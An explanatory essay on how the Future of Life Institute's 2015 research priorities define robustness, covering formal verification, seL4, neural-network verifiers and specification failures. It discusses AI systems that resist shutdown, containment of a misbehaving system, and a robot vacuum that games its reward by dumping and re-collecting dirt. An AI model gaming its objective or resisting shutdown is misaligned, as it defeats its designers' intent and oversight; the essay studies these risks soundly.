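# Robustness in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 Research Priorities for Beneficial AI

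## Where the 2015 research priorities came from and what they contain

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* is a research agenda by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from new technology, released it with an open letter in January 2015. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. Dewey was then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was FLI's president.

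The twelve-page priorities document recommends research in economics, law, ethics and computer science. It uses "robust" broadly, to describe an AI system whose benefits are guaranteed, and explains this as the demand that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." It sorts the ways a system can fall short into four areas of research: verification, validity, security and control. Machine-learning researchers later came to use "robustness" more narrowly, for a trained model's ability to keep performing well on shifted, unusual or hostile inputs. The 2015 sense also covers an operating system mathematically proven not to crash and a car that safely returns control to its driver.

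### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

The document is tied to a conference, The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges, which met in San Juan from January 2 to 5, 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes the arrangements in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). FLI, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge provided money and organizational help. The scientific committee included Russell, Tegmark, all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and research directors from Google and Microsoft. The organizers admitted no press and applied Chatham House Rules, so nobody could share another participant's remarks without permission. They also kept the meeting quiet until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

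Four three-hour sessions filled most of the program. They covered the economic impact of AI, how and when people might build human-level AI, the "intelligence explosion" (the idea that an AI able to improve itself could set off very rapid gains), and law and ethics. No session was mainly about verification or computer security, although the notes for the intelligence-explosion session list the containment of an AI system as a topic. The fourfold division of robustness does not appear in the program, which suggests that it came from the drafters rather than the participants. The priorities document did take other material from the program. The organizers joked in the program that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual US traffic deaths, manufacturers would receive 16,000 lawsuits and no thank-you notes, and the document repeats the joke with 40,000 deaths and 20,000 lawsuits.

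Accounts differ slightly on whether the priorities document or the conference came first. Within a month of the conference, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, presented the priorities as a result of it in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015). But a participant wrote on the Future of Humanity Institute's website (2015) that the open letter was already circulating at the meeting, and the letter refers to the priorities document as an attachment. Probably a draft existed by early January and the attendees commented on it. A note on the document's first page credits Russell, Dewey and Tegmark with the initial version and János Kramár and Richard Mallah, two of the conference's local organizers, with "major input." It thanks about fifteen others for feedback, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Luke Muehlhauser of the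 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studied the risks of very capable AI.

FLI made the letter public on January 11, 2015, in Galef's (2015) *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported just over 70 signatories that day. The number passed 1,000 early on, according to *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* in the trade publication CIO. The counter on FLI's page for the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), has since reached 11,251. That page is dated October 28, 2015.

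The signatories were a broad group. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the researchers most closely associated with deep learning; DeepMind's founders; the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI); Stephen Hawking; Elon Musk; and writers on catastrophic AI risk such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The letter they signed is quite general. It is a few paragraphs long and shares much of its text word for word with the introduction to the priorities document. It recommends more research on making capable systems robust and beneficial, and refers to the attached document for examples, but it doesn't include that document's four categories. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone thought the research worthwhile, but weak evidence that they accepted the categories.

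The letter's authorship is less certain than the document's. *AI Magazine*, AAAI's quarterly, reprinted the letter at the end of 2015 as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, with a suggested citation that credited ten authors, beginning with Russell. They are the first ten signatories on FLI's list, in the same order, so they may have been credited only for convenience in cataloging. The letter lists Tegmark as the contact for questions.

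After the announcement, Musk gave FLI $10 million for a grant program on January 15, and FLI released its call for proposals on January 22 (Kumar 2016, *Grants Timeline*). The surviving January text of the priorities document is marked "Last updated January 23, 2015," so the earliest signatories saw an earlier version.

FLI also produced a longer companion, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. The survey is undated, but it addresses "potential grantees," so it is probably the expanded document that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, says FLI published alongside the call for grant applications. It reuses most of the priorities document and adds long lists of specific questions, as well as sections on forecasting and policy.

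### How the document is laid out

After a short introduction on the state of the field, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" divides its priorities into short-term and long-term. The short-term part has three divisions. The first covers economic questions: which jobs machines will take over and in what order, which markets AI will disrupt, which policies would help, and whether measures such as GDP per head still capture what matters. The second covers law and ethics, including liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and the professional duties of computer scientists. The third is computer science for robust AI, where the four categories first appear.

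The long-term part concerns systems that could learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. It covers the same four categories of robustness research, but not economics or law, so robustness is the only subject covered throughout the document.

Russell and colleagues justify the long-term part by comparing it to insurance. They say that few researchers would confidently call the chance of such systems negligible, and that a non-negligible chance is enough to warrant a modest investment, much as the small chance of a fire warrants insuring a house. They do not claim that such systems are likely. They cite confident denials that proved wrong, such as the physicist Ernest Rutherford's remark in 1933 that atomic energy was "moonshine." These examples are one-sided, because AI also has a history of premature optimism. The companion survey includes the question of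 how many early AI scientists believed that success was close. The argument still holds despite this mixed record, because it requires only that nobody can rule the possibility out. Russell and colleagues do not say how large a modest investment would be.

Two recurring terms help describe the four categories. An *agent* is a system that perceives its environment and acts in it, from a simple thermostat to a self-driving car. A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system is required to do, such as "never exceed the speed limit."

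| Category | Aim | Question attached to it | Short-term topics | Long-term topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Prove that a system has certain formal properties | "Did I build the system right?" | Proofs about software and about learning agents | Systems that modify themselves |
| Validity | Ensure that a system meeting its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviors or consequences | "Did I build the right system?" | Faulty requirements, false assumptions, machine ethics | Learning human values, foundations of decision-making |
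| Security | Prevent intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties | None | Exploitable bugs, detecting intrusions | Containing a system that may itself misbehave |
| Control | Keep meaningful human control once a system is running | "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" | Handover between vehicle and driver | Systems that do not resist shutdown |

Security is the only category without a question. The companion survey supplies one, "How can I prevent unauthorized access?", but it is narrower than the definition it accompanies, because a person can manipulate a system without unauthorized access by using inputs the system accepts from anyone.

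### Boehm's two questions

Software engineers had been asking versions of the document's verification and validity questions for three decades. The usual source is Barry Boehm's 1984 article in *IEEE Software*. GlobalSpec's extract from the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits Boehm with the questions "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. Russell and colleagues changed "product" to "system," "validation" to "validity" and the present tense to the past. They do not cite Boehm, perhaps because the phrases were already in common use.

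The borrowing also shifted the meaning of validation. Lecture slides from UC Irvine reproduce Boehm's formal definitions next to the two questions. Verification means checking that the output of each development phase fulfills the requirements that the previous phase set. Validation means evaluating the finished software to ensure that it complies with its requirements. Under these definitions, both activities check software against existing written requirements. Validity in the 2015 sense concerns a system that meets its formal requirements but may still behave badly, possibly because the requirements were wrong. This is closer to Boehm's informal question about validation than to the formal definition, since a team can satisfy every written requirement and still build the wrong thing.

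A delivery robot's specification might require it to reach the customer's door within ten minutes. Verification would prove that it always does so, under stated assumptions about traffic and terrain. If the robot meets the deadline by cutting across flower beds, the proof still holds, but the robot has a validity problem. Someone who gives it a false address is attacking its security. Whether its owner can call it back mid-delivery is a question of control.

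The control question keeps the joking tone of the series but changes its subject. Boehm's questions apply during development, before anyone relies on the product, while the control question assumes that development has gone wrong and the system is already in use. Security fits the series least well because it involves an adversary, which neither of Boehm's questions mentions. That may be why the paper gives it no slogan.

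### Machine learning in January 2015

The document dates from the deep learning era, but its view of AI systems can fairly be called pre-deep-learning.

*Training* means adjusting a program's internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs fit a set of examples. *Deep learning* means training neural networks with many layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below. In 2012, a deep network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the main annual image recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up. By 2014, deep networks dominated the contest.

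Researchers knew about their weaknesses as well. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on, as when a pedestrian detector trained on daylight pictures is used at night. An *adversarial example* is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had described such examples for deep image classifiers in December 2013, in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*. Sutskever, one of Szegedy's co-authors, appears in the group photograph from Puerto Rico and signed the open letter.

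Very little of this appears in the document. The January text never uses the phrase "deep learning". It lists image classification among recent successes without mentioning the method behind it. It mentions neural networks once, in a sentence on verification that cites three works from 2006 and 2010, before the 2012 result. None of the 95 references is about adversarial examples.

The companion survey cites Szegedy's paper in one item, which appears under long-term control in a list of questions about agent architectures. The survey proposes analyzing how the "discontinuity/instability" of deep learning could affect agents that use deep networks to learn by trial and error, and what new kinds of risky behavior might follow. As a possible safeguard, it suggests requiring an agent to have at least two distinct perspectives on a situation before characterizing it. A reader today would look for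 this item under security, because an attacker can exploit the weakness, or under validity, because the model fails on inputs its designers did not anticipate.

This is partly because Russell and colleagues picture an agent as a set of separate modules: a predictive model of the world, an estimate of its current state, a utility function that scores outcomes, a policy that picks actions, and a part that learns. An engineer can inspect such an agent's goal on its own and prove things about one module at a time. A deep network trained from raw input to final output isn't divided this way, and nobody can point to the parameters that hold its goal. The document does discuss learning, but mainly as one module among several and as a complication for proofs.

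The 2015 research priorities discuss distribution shift without using the term. They note that the mathematical guarantees then available for learning mostly assume that examples are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, and call this setting "somewhat unrealistic." The long-term section calls for research on how a system's learned versions of human concepts would or would not carry over to "radically new contexts," and notes that little such work existed.

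### The *AI Magazine* version

A revised text appeared in the magazine's Winter 2015 issue as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). By then the letter had nearly 7,000 signatures, and the copy that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) posted under the same title in February 2016 gives the number as over 8,000. The structure, the four categories and the questions are the same as in the January version.

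The most visible change in the magazine text is a new conclusion, which rejects critics' description of the agenda as "anti-AI" and adds that AI researchers have a duty to ensure that the technology's impact is beneficial. The section on autonomous weapons now refers to having responsibility and liability "remain associated with specific human actors," where the January text referred to distributing them. It also includes a new question about the use of such weapons by oppressors and terrorists. The account of inverse reinforcement learning, a technique in which a system infers someone's preferences by watching what they do, now assumes that the person is rational or nearly so. The January text assumed that the person was a reinforcement learner, meaning someone who learns by pursuing rewards.

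The revision does not reflect the further year of progress in deep learning. It still does not use the phrase or mention adversarial examples. The verification section no longer includes a passage on machine learning that called for ways of "making strong statements about the performance of machine learning algorithms." The long-term section on validity still refers back to strong guarantees for machine learning as "an area we highlighted for short-term validity research." That reference was already wrong in the January version, where the passage was under verification rather than validity, and it was left in the magazine version after the passage was cut.

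## Verification: was the system built right?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies its specification. Testing checks a program on only some inputs, while a proof covers every permitted input. Engineers describe the system and the requirement in a formal language, in which each expression has a single exact meaning, and then write a proof that a computer can check. Russell and colleagues use "verification" a little more broadly, for methods that yield "high confidence" that a system will satisfy formal constraints, so the term also covers some statistical guarantees.

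According to Research Priorities for Beneficial AI, a verification theorem for an agent has the form "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." φ (phi) and ψ (psi) each stand for a list of precise statements. The theorem guarantees nothing about the agent's behavior if the environment violates any assumption in φ.

### A braking controller

Take a car with an automatic brake. The requirement ψ is that the car never hits a stationary obstacle. The assumptions φ might be these:

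- The car travels at no more than 20 meters per second (72 km/h).
- The sensor detects every obstacle 50 meters ahead, and no obstacle first appears closer than that.
- The brakes take hold within half a second of detection.
- They then slow the car by at least 8 meters per second every second, a reasonable figure for a dry road.

The car covers some distance before the brakes take hold and some more while braking. With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the total is

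d = vt + v²/2a = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 8) = 10 + 25 = 35 meters.

The car has 50 meters, so it stops with 15 to spare. A proof about the actual controller has to hold at every moment of the maneuver, and engineers usually do this with an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that no later step can make false. Here the invariant is that the remaining gap is at least v²/2a. When the brakes take hold, the gap is 40 meters and v²/2a is 25. Each meter of travel then shortens the gap by one meter but also reduces v²/2a by at least one meter, so the gap stays larger than v²/2a until the car stops.

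On a wet road the deceleration might be only 4 meters per second squared. The car then needs 60 meters to stop and hits the obstacle at about 9 meters per second. The proof is still correct, but its assumption φ was false. Engineers could weaken φ to cover wet roads, but the theorem would hold only for speeds up to about 18 meters per second. If φ also had to allow for a pedestrian who steps out 10 meters ahead and stands still, the limit would be about 9 meters per second even on a dry road. A weaker φ covers more situations but requires the car to drive more slowly. Whether φ is a good choice is a question of validity, which no proof can settle.

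### The seL4 kernel

The document's main example of success is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls access to memory and hardware, so a bug in it can crash every program that runs on it. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says it has 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code. The original proof covers 7,500 lines of the C and leaves out the assembly code and the code that starts the kernel. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or roughly 27 lines for each line of verified code. People wrote it by hand, and a program called Isabelle checked it. The whole project, including design and implementation, took about 25 person-years. About 12 of those went into the kernel proof, and much of the rest went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

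The proof establishes functional correctness, meaning that the C code always behaves as an abstract description of the kernel prescribes, so the kernel never crashes or performs an unsafe operation. The theorem's assumptions, φ, include a correct compiler (the program that translates C into machine instructions), correct assembly code and correct hardware. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later shortened that list by proving that the machine code correctly implements the C, though they still assumed correct hardware. They also proved that the kernel enforces its rules on which programs may access what.

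Klein and colleagues had designed the kernel so that they could verify it, and Russell and colleagues hope that AI developers will do the same. They want AI systems to run on verified foundations, and they want the agents themselves to be verified by proving something about each module and combining the results according to how the modules connect. In the braking example, one team would prove a detection range for the sensor, another would prove a stopping distance for the brakes, and a third would use both results to prove that no collisions occur. Russell and colleagues concede that researchers lack a formal "algebra" for describing and comparing designs of more elaborate agents, such as those that reason about how long to keep reasoning.

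### Partly unknown environments

Russell and colleagues write that perhaps the most salient difference between verifying AI and verifying traditional software is how much designers know about the environment the system will run in. Software engineers can define a kernel's correctness against a fixed and known machine, but a robot's designers have no such description of the street it will move through.

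To get around this, the paper suggests proving that a system "acts correctly given the knowledge that it has," and cites 2013 work by Louise Dennis and colleagues. For the car, the theorem would become that if the controller's memory contains an obstacle closer than 35 meters, the controller applies the brakes fully. Engineers can prove this from the program alone, without modeling roads or weather. The proof is also useful after an accident because it rules out one possible cause.

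The drawback is that the theorem no longer covers obstacles, only records of obstacles. If the sensor overlooks a white trailer against a bright sky, the controller does nothing, as the theorem allows, and the car crashes. The hard part is now perception, which modern cars usually handle with a neural network. Engineers also need to know where a system stores its beliefs, which is easy in a modular agent with a labeled memory. In the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Russell and Tegmark, consider requiring a chatbot never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful. They point out that this would first require a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs, which is difficult for a black-box model.

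### Components that learn

Designers often let a system learn what they could not tell it in advance, and this makes verification harder again. The code that carries out the learning may be correct while the behavior it produces is not. For guarantees about the behavior, the document turns to statistical learning theory and its "probably approximately correct" bounds. It complains that these need "prohibitively large sample sizes" but gives no formula. The simplest textbook version is

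m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Here m is the number of training examples, |H| is the number of rules the learner could end up with, ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and δ is the acceptable chance that an unlucky sample leads the learner to a rule with an error rate above ε. Such a rule gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). Since there are |H| rules, the chance that any such rule gets all m examples right is below |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

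A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has up to 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. For ε = 0.01, the formula requires about 2.2 billion examples. δ hardly matters, because cutting it from one in a hundred to one in a million adds fewer than a thousand examples.

Real networks need far fewer training examples than the formula requires. The 2012 image network had about 60 million parameters and learned from about 1.2 million pictures. At its error rate of roughly 15 percent, the formula would require almost 9 billion.

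The bound makes the usual assumption of independent examples and no distribution shift, and it also requires the learner to find a rule that fits every example. The number is so large because |H| counts every possible setting of the parameters equally, however unlikely training is to reach it. A large network can learn the real labels of a set of photographs, but it can also memorize randomly assigned labels, and then it does no better than chance on new photographs. H is the same in both cases, so a bound that depends only on its size gives the same number for both. That number of examples is always enough under the bound's assumptions, but it has little to do with how many a network needs in practice. Dalrymple and colleagues still described a rigorous theory of how deep networks generalize as something to build toward.

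Guarantees require far fewer examples once training is over. A tester who tries one finished network on fresh examples is checking a single rule, so |H| = 1 and ln|H| = 0. For ε and δ of 0.01, about 460 examples without an error are enough, whatever the size of the network. But this guarantee covers only the average error rate, and an error in every hundred braking decisions would be terrible. Ruling out rarer failures takes more testing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a car that drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once per million miles, but the same formula gives that conclusion only about 63 percent confidence. For 95 percent, the car would need to drive about three million miles without intervention. They add that the inference also fails if conditions change, for example if human drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive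 around them.

### Systems that modify themselves

The long-term part of the document discusses how to verify a system that rewrites itself, possibly many times, and reports an obstacle from mathematical logic.

Suppose a program takes only actions that it can prove safe in a formal system T, and it considers replacing itself with a more capable successor that follows the same rule. The program can't check the successor's future actions individually, because they aren't known in advance. It has to prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. Since the successor also reasons in T, this amounts to proving in T that proofs in T are trustworthy. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Martin Löb later showed that if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true," then T already proves S. If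 T proved its own trustworthiness for every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The program could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

Russell and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear whether or how researchers could overcome this obstacle. It concerns only blanket trust in a successor's reasoning, and does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular new braking controller preserves the invariant. Engineers can also keep the proof checker outside the system, where the system cannot rewrite it.

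Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a more recent impossibility result in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, trust as the assumption that the system is safe, and artificial general intelligence as always matching or exceeding human capability. They prove that the three are incompatible under these definitions. The definitions are very strict. A system that declines to answer when it can't be certain is still safe in their sense, but it no longer matches people on every question, and many users would accept that limitation.

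### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

Neural-network verification was a small specialty in 2015 and now has an annual competition. The 2025 round had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 round, which ended in Lisbon in July, had thirteen tools and 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

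Each task has the form "if φ then ψ". Usually φ allows small changes to a particular input and ψ requires the network's answer to stay the same, a property called local robustness. The tool has to prove that the task's property holds, or find a counterexample, before time runs out.

Most of the leading tools propagate bounds. If a neuron computes x − y and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, its output lies between −1 and 1. The tool carries ranges like this through all the layers. If the final ranges guarantee that the correct label scores highest, the property holds. The ranges are often too wide because the simplest version ignores how quantities depend on each other. It would also give x − x the range −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. When the final ranges overlap, the tool splits the problem into cases, for instance one where a certain neuron is active and one where it isn't, and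 bounds each case separately. Every split can double the number of cases, so the tools run out of time on many hard tasks.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 tasks (about 94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That rate doesn't apply to networks in general, because the people who propose benchmarks choose tasks to suit the competition and often discard ones that are too easy. A selection of benchmarks gives a better idea of the scale.

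| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | What the tool tries to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Turn advice meets safety rules across ranges of flight conditions |
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | All variants of a sentence get the same class |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives tiny changes in color |
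| Generator of road images (cGAN) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The vehicle in the image is at about the requested distance |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | The label survives changes to one or more pixels |

Parameter counts alone are misleading here. The image generator is large but takes only five numbers as input. VGG-16 is larger still, but in some of its tasks only one pixel changes. The transformers share their basic architecture with today's language models, but the benchmark's designers shrank them to two or three layers to make verification feasible. They classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

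Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include results for image classifiers trained to be provably robust. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, one such network was correct about 83.5 percent of the time. For 66 percent of the pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's answer was correct and would stay the same under any change of up to 2/255 in the color values. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design had 57 percent accuracy, and its correct answers could be proved robust for 35 percent of the pictures. Across six networks of this kind, 5 percent of the attempted proofs were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

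Because the proofs depend on assumptions, they can also establish less about the real system than they appear to. In one benchmark, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. No one can specify which images a camera might produce, so the researchers added a second network that generates images from the aircraft's position and heading, and the tools verify the two networks together. The theorem applies to the real aircraft only as far as the generated images resemble the camera's. In the sentence benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes the list as input.

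Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, gave 94. Rounding is a further problem, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while real networks compute with limited precision. An independent program checked every step of the seL4 proof, but the competition does not yet require anything comparable. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring tools to output proofs that others can check is a longer-term goal.

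Verification has barely reached language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two of the main techniques as applicable only to small networks so far, though it expects individual properties to become provable for models with billions of parameters. It also describes φ as hard to specify for text, because no adequate mathematical model exists for the ways a text can change while keeping its meaning. For a picture, by contrast, "a small change" has an obvious mathematical definition.

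*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts to verify a larger model, GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The method slightly perturbs the numbers that encode the input and bounds the effect on the model's prediction of the next word or word fragment. In the stricter of two settings, it certified 40 percent of the 50 test inputs against perturbations of up to 0.002. The looser setting certified 54 percent, but some of those certificates were wrong, so the researchers adopted the stricter one. They then looked for remaining errors by random sampling and deliberate attack and found none, which is good evidence but not proof that the certificates are correct.

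### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is the closest thing to a successor to the 2015 verification program. It proposes that developers of dangerous AI systems supply three things: a *world model*, which describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. The first two correspond to φ and ψ. The paper grades possible verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary testing falls near the bottom, and the paper counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong.

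Under the proposal, a developer may offer an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible. In the paper's self-driving example, monitors check during the trip whether the assumptions still hold, and if they don't, a backup system takes over with a smaller set of safety rules. In the braking example, a monitor that detected rain could lower the speed limit before an obstacle appeared.

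Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that this moves the problem without solving it, because the developer still has to convince people that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort studying the threats directly. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an August 2024 post, that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules, so people should be very skeptical that proofs will give strong protection against major AI threats in the near term. A co-author of the position paper replied to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and called them the most substantive published critiques.

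The position paper anticipates the objection about world models and gives three answers. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps still holds with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This is correct, but the errors add up quickly. A controller that makes 20 decisions a second makes 72,000 in an hour, so even a one-in-a-million chance of error per step leaves an hourly guarantee of only 93 percent. The second answer is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be so, but people may not be able to read and audit the model inside such an AI, and the proposal prefers models that they can. The third answer is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at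 least makes them explicit. This is the most convincing answer, though it doesn't establish that proofs are worth the effort.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replied in the comments on Dickson's post that engineers need not verify arbitrary systems because they can design systems for verification from the start. He added that physicists already have complete laws for everyday phenomena. Another commenter doubted that these laws help much in practice, arguing that nobody has derived the details of how water freezes from fundamental physics without relying on observations of water.

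Another commenter raised a problem about ψ that is probably harder. Engineers can specify what a program should do and prove that it does it. But to prove that the program will never, by sending a series of innocent-looking requests, set off an unknown bug in some database server elsewhere on the internet, they would have to describe every way in which the rest of the world can break. This is difficult even for computers, whose behavior is exact, and the commenter expected it to be far harder for biology, where someone might want to prove that a piece of synthetic DNA is harmless.

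Since 2024, the debate has changed most over how much labor proofs require. Dalrymple and colleagues admitted that strong guarantees took a lot of expert labor even for simple software, but they expected AI to take over much of it, as it is now doing. The runner-up in the 2026 competition, Vibecheck, scored within 3 percent of the winner in the main track and had no answers marked wrong. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies language models to proving theorems about seL4 itself. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities could certify it within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), partly because experts had already vetted the formal statement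 it had to prove, whereas nobody has a vetted φ for city traffic or a vetted ψ for harmless advice.

Later in the same discussion, Omohundro explained that his aims were more modest than verifying the behavior of a general AI. He wanted to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, and to have untrusted AI systems supply designs with proofs that a simple, trusted program could check. Hardware was one of his priorities, and the position paper gives the example of AI chips that provably work only in a permitted location. It also notes that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. For a chip like that, ψ can be stated in one sentence, and φ describes a device that engineers designed themselves.

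## Validity: was the right system built?

A correct proof that an agent will meet requirements ψ if assumptions φ hold does not guarantee that the agent will be beneficial. Russell and colleagues describe two ways in which a verified agent can still do harm. First, φ may be false in the real world, and the agent may then violate ψ. Second, the agent may satisfy ψ and still behave in ways that people find highly undesirable, either because ψ is wrong in itself or because ψ is a sensible requirement only when φ holds.

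The braking controller from the previous section can go wrong in all of these ways. The crash on the wet road came from a false φ. Suppose φ also includes the assumption that no vehicle follows closely. If a truck is ten meters behind, the car stops in time and satisfies ψ, but the truck runs into it. The same stop would have been harmless without the truck. ψ is also wrong because it covers only stationary obstacles. Even if every assumption holds, the controller can satisfy ψ and still hit a cyclist riding slowly ahead.

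Whether a failure counts as a wrong ψ or a false φ depends partly on which assumptions engineers write down. If they add "there are no cyclists" to φ, the collision with the cyclist becomes a failure of φ. The difference still matters in practice because a monitor like the rain detector can catch a false assumption during the trip. A wrong ψ sets off no alarm, since the system is doing what its engineers asked.

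Even a better proof could not show that satisfying the formal requirement ψ leads to good results, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition apart from ψ. Engineers first have to decide what good behavior means in each domain, and Russell and colleagues treat this as partly a question of how much computation an ethical standard requires. A car with half a second to react cannot use a standard that takes longer to apply, so ethicists and computer scientists may have to design a simpler rule that approximates it.

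### Failures in verified software

Russell and colleagues call specification errors "ubiquitous in software verification." False assumptions may be even more common. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched for bugs in three verified systems that keep data consistent across several servers. In more than eight months they found 16, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven came from false assumptions about the network and the surrounding code, three were in the verification tools, and only two were in specifications. One server was written on the assumption that a single call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part arrived. One of the faulty specifications did not require a server to carry out each request exactly once, so a server could process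 a duplicated request twice and still meet the specification.

The sample is small and probably makes specifications look better than they usually are. Computer scientists agree on mathematical definitions of consistent data, but not of safe driving or a clean house. Even for ordinary code, *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports specification bugs that had lasted for years. One check applied only when a number was both below b − 5 and at least b + 5, which is impossible, so the check never ran and the code always passed.

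A technique called mutation helps find gaps in a specification. *MutDafny* (2025) applies it to programs in Dafny, a language with built-in verification. The tool makes small changes to a verified program and tries to verify it again. If a change alters what the program does and the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak, because both versions satisfy it. This can reveal missing requirements, but it can't show whether the stated requirements are the right ones.

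A case from April 2026 involves both a false assumption and a missing requirement. Ten AI agents had written a file compression program and proved it correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their main theorem was that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, another AI agent ran the program 105 million times to look for bugs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean proof assumes to be correct. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash the program's archive reader, which nobody had verified.

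### The robot vacuum cleaner

The document illustrates a wrong ψ with a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its container onto the floor, its best strategy is to dump the dirt and collect it again. *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) gives an earlier version in a footnote, in which a clever agent brings in a load of dirt every morning and quickly cleans it up.

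Suppose the floor has 10 units of dirt, and the robot has time for 20 cycles of vacuuming and earns a point for each unit it collects. A robot that works as intended collects all 10 units in the first cycle and nothing afterward, so it scores 10. A robot that vacuums up the dirt and dumps it back out in every cycle scores 20 × 10 = 200, which is 20 times as much, but it leaves all 10 units on the floor.

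The designers could subtract a point for every unit dumped, which would reduce the second robot's score to zero. But a robot that knocks over a plant pot and vacuums up 5 units of soil would score 15, while the useful one would still score 10. The designers could add a rule about plant pots, but they would need another rule for each new way of making a mess.

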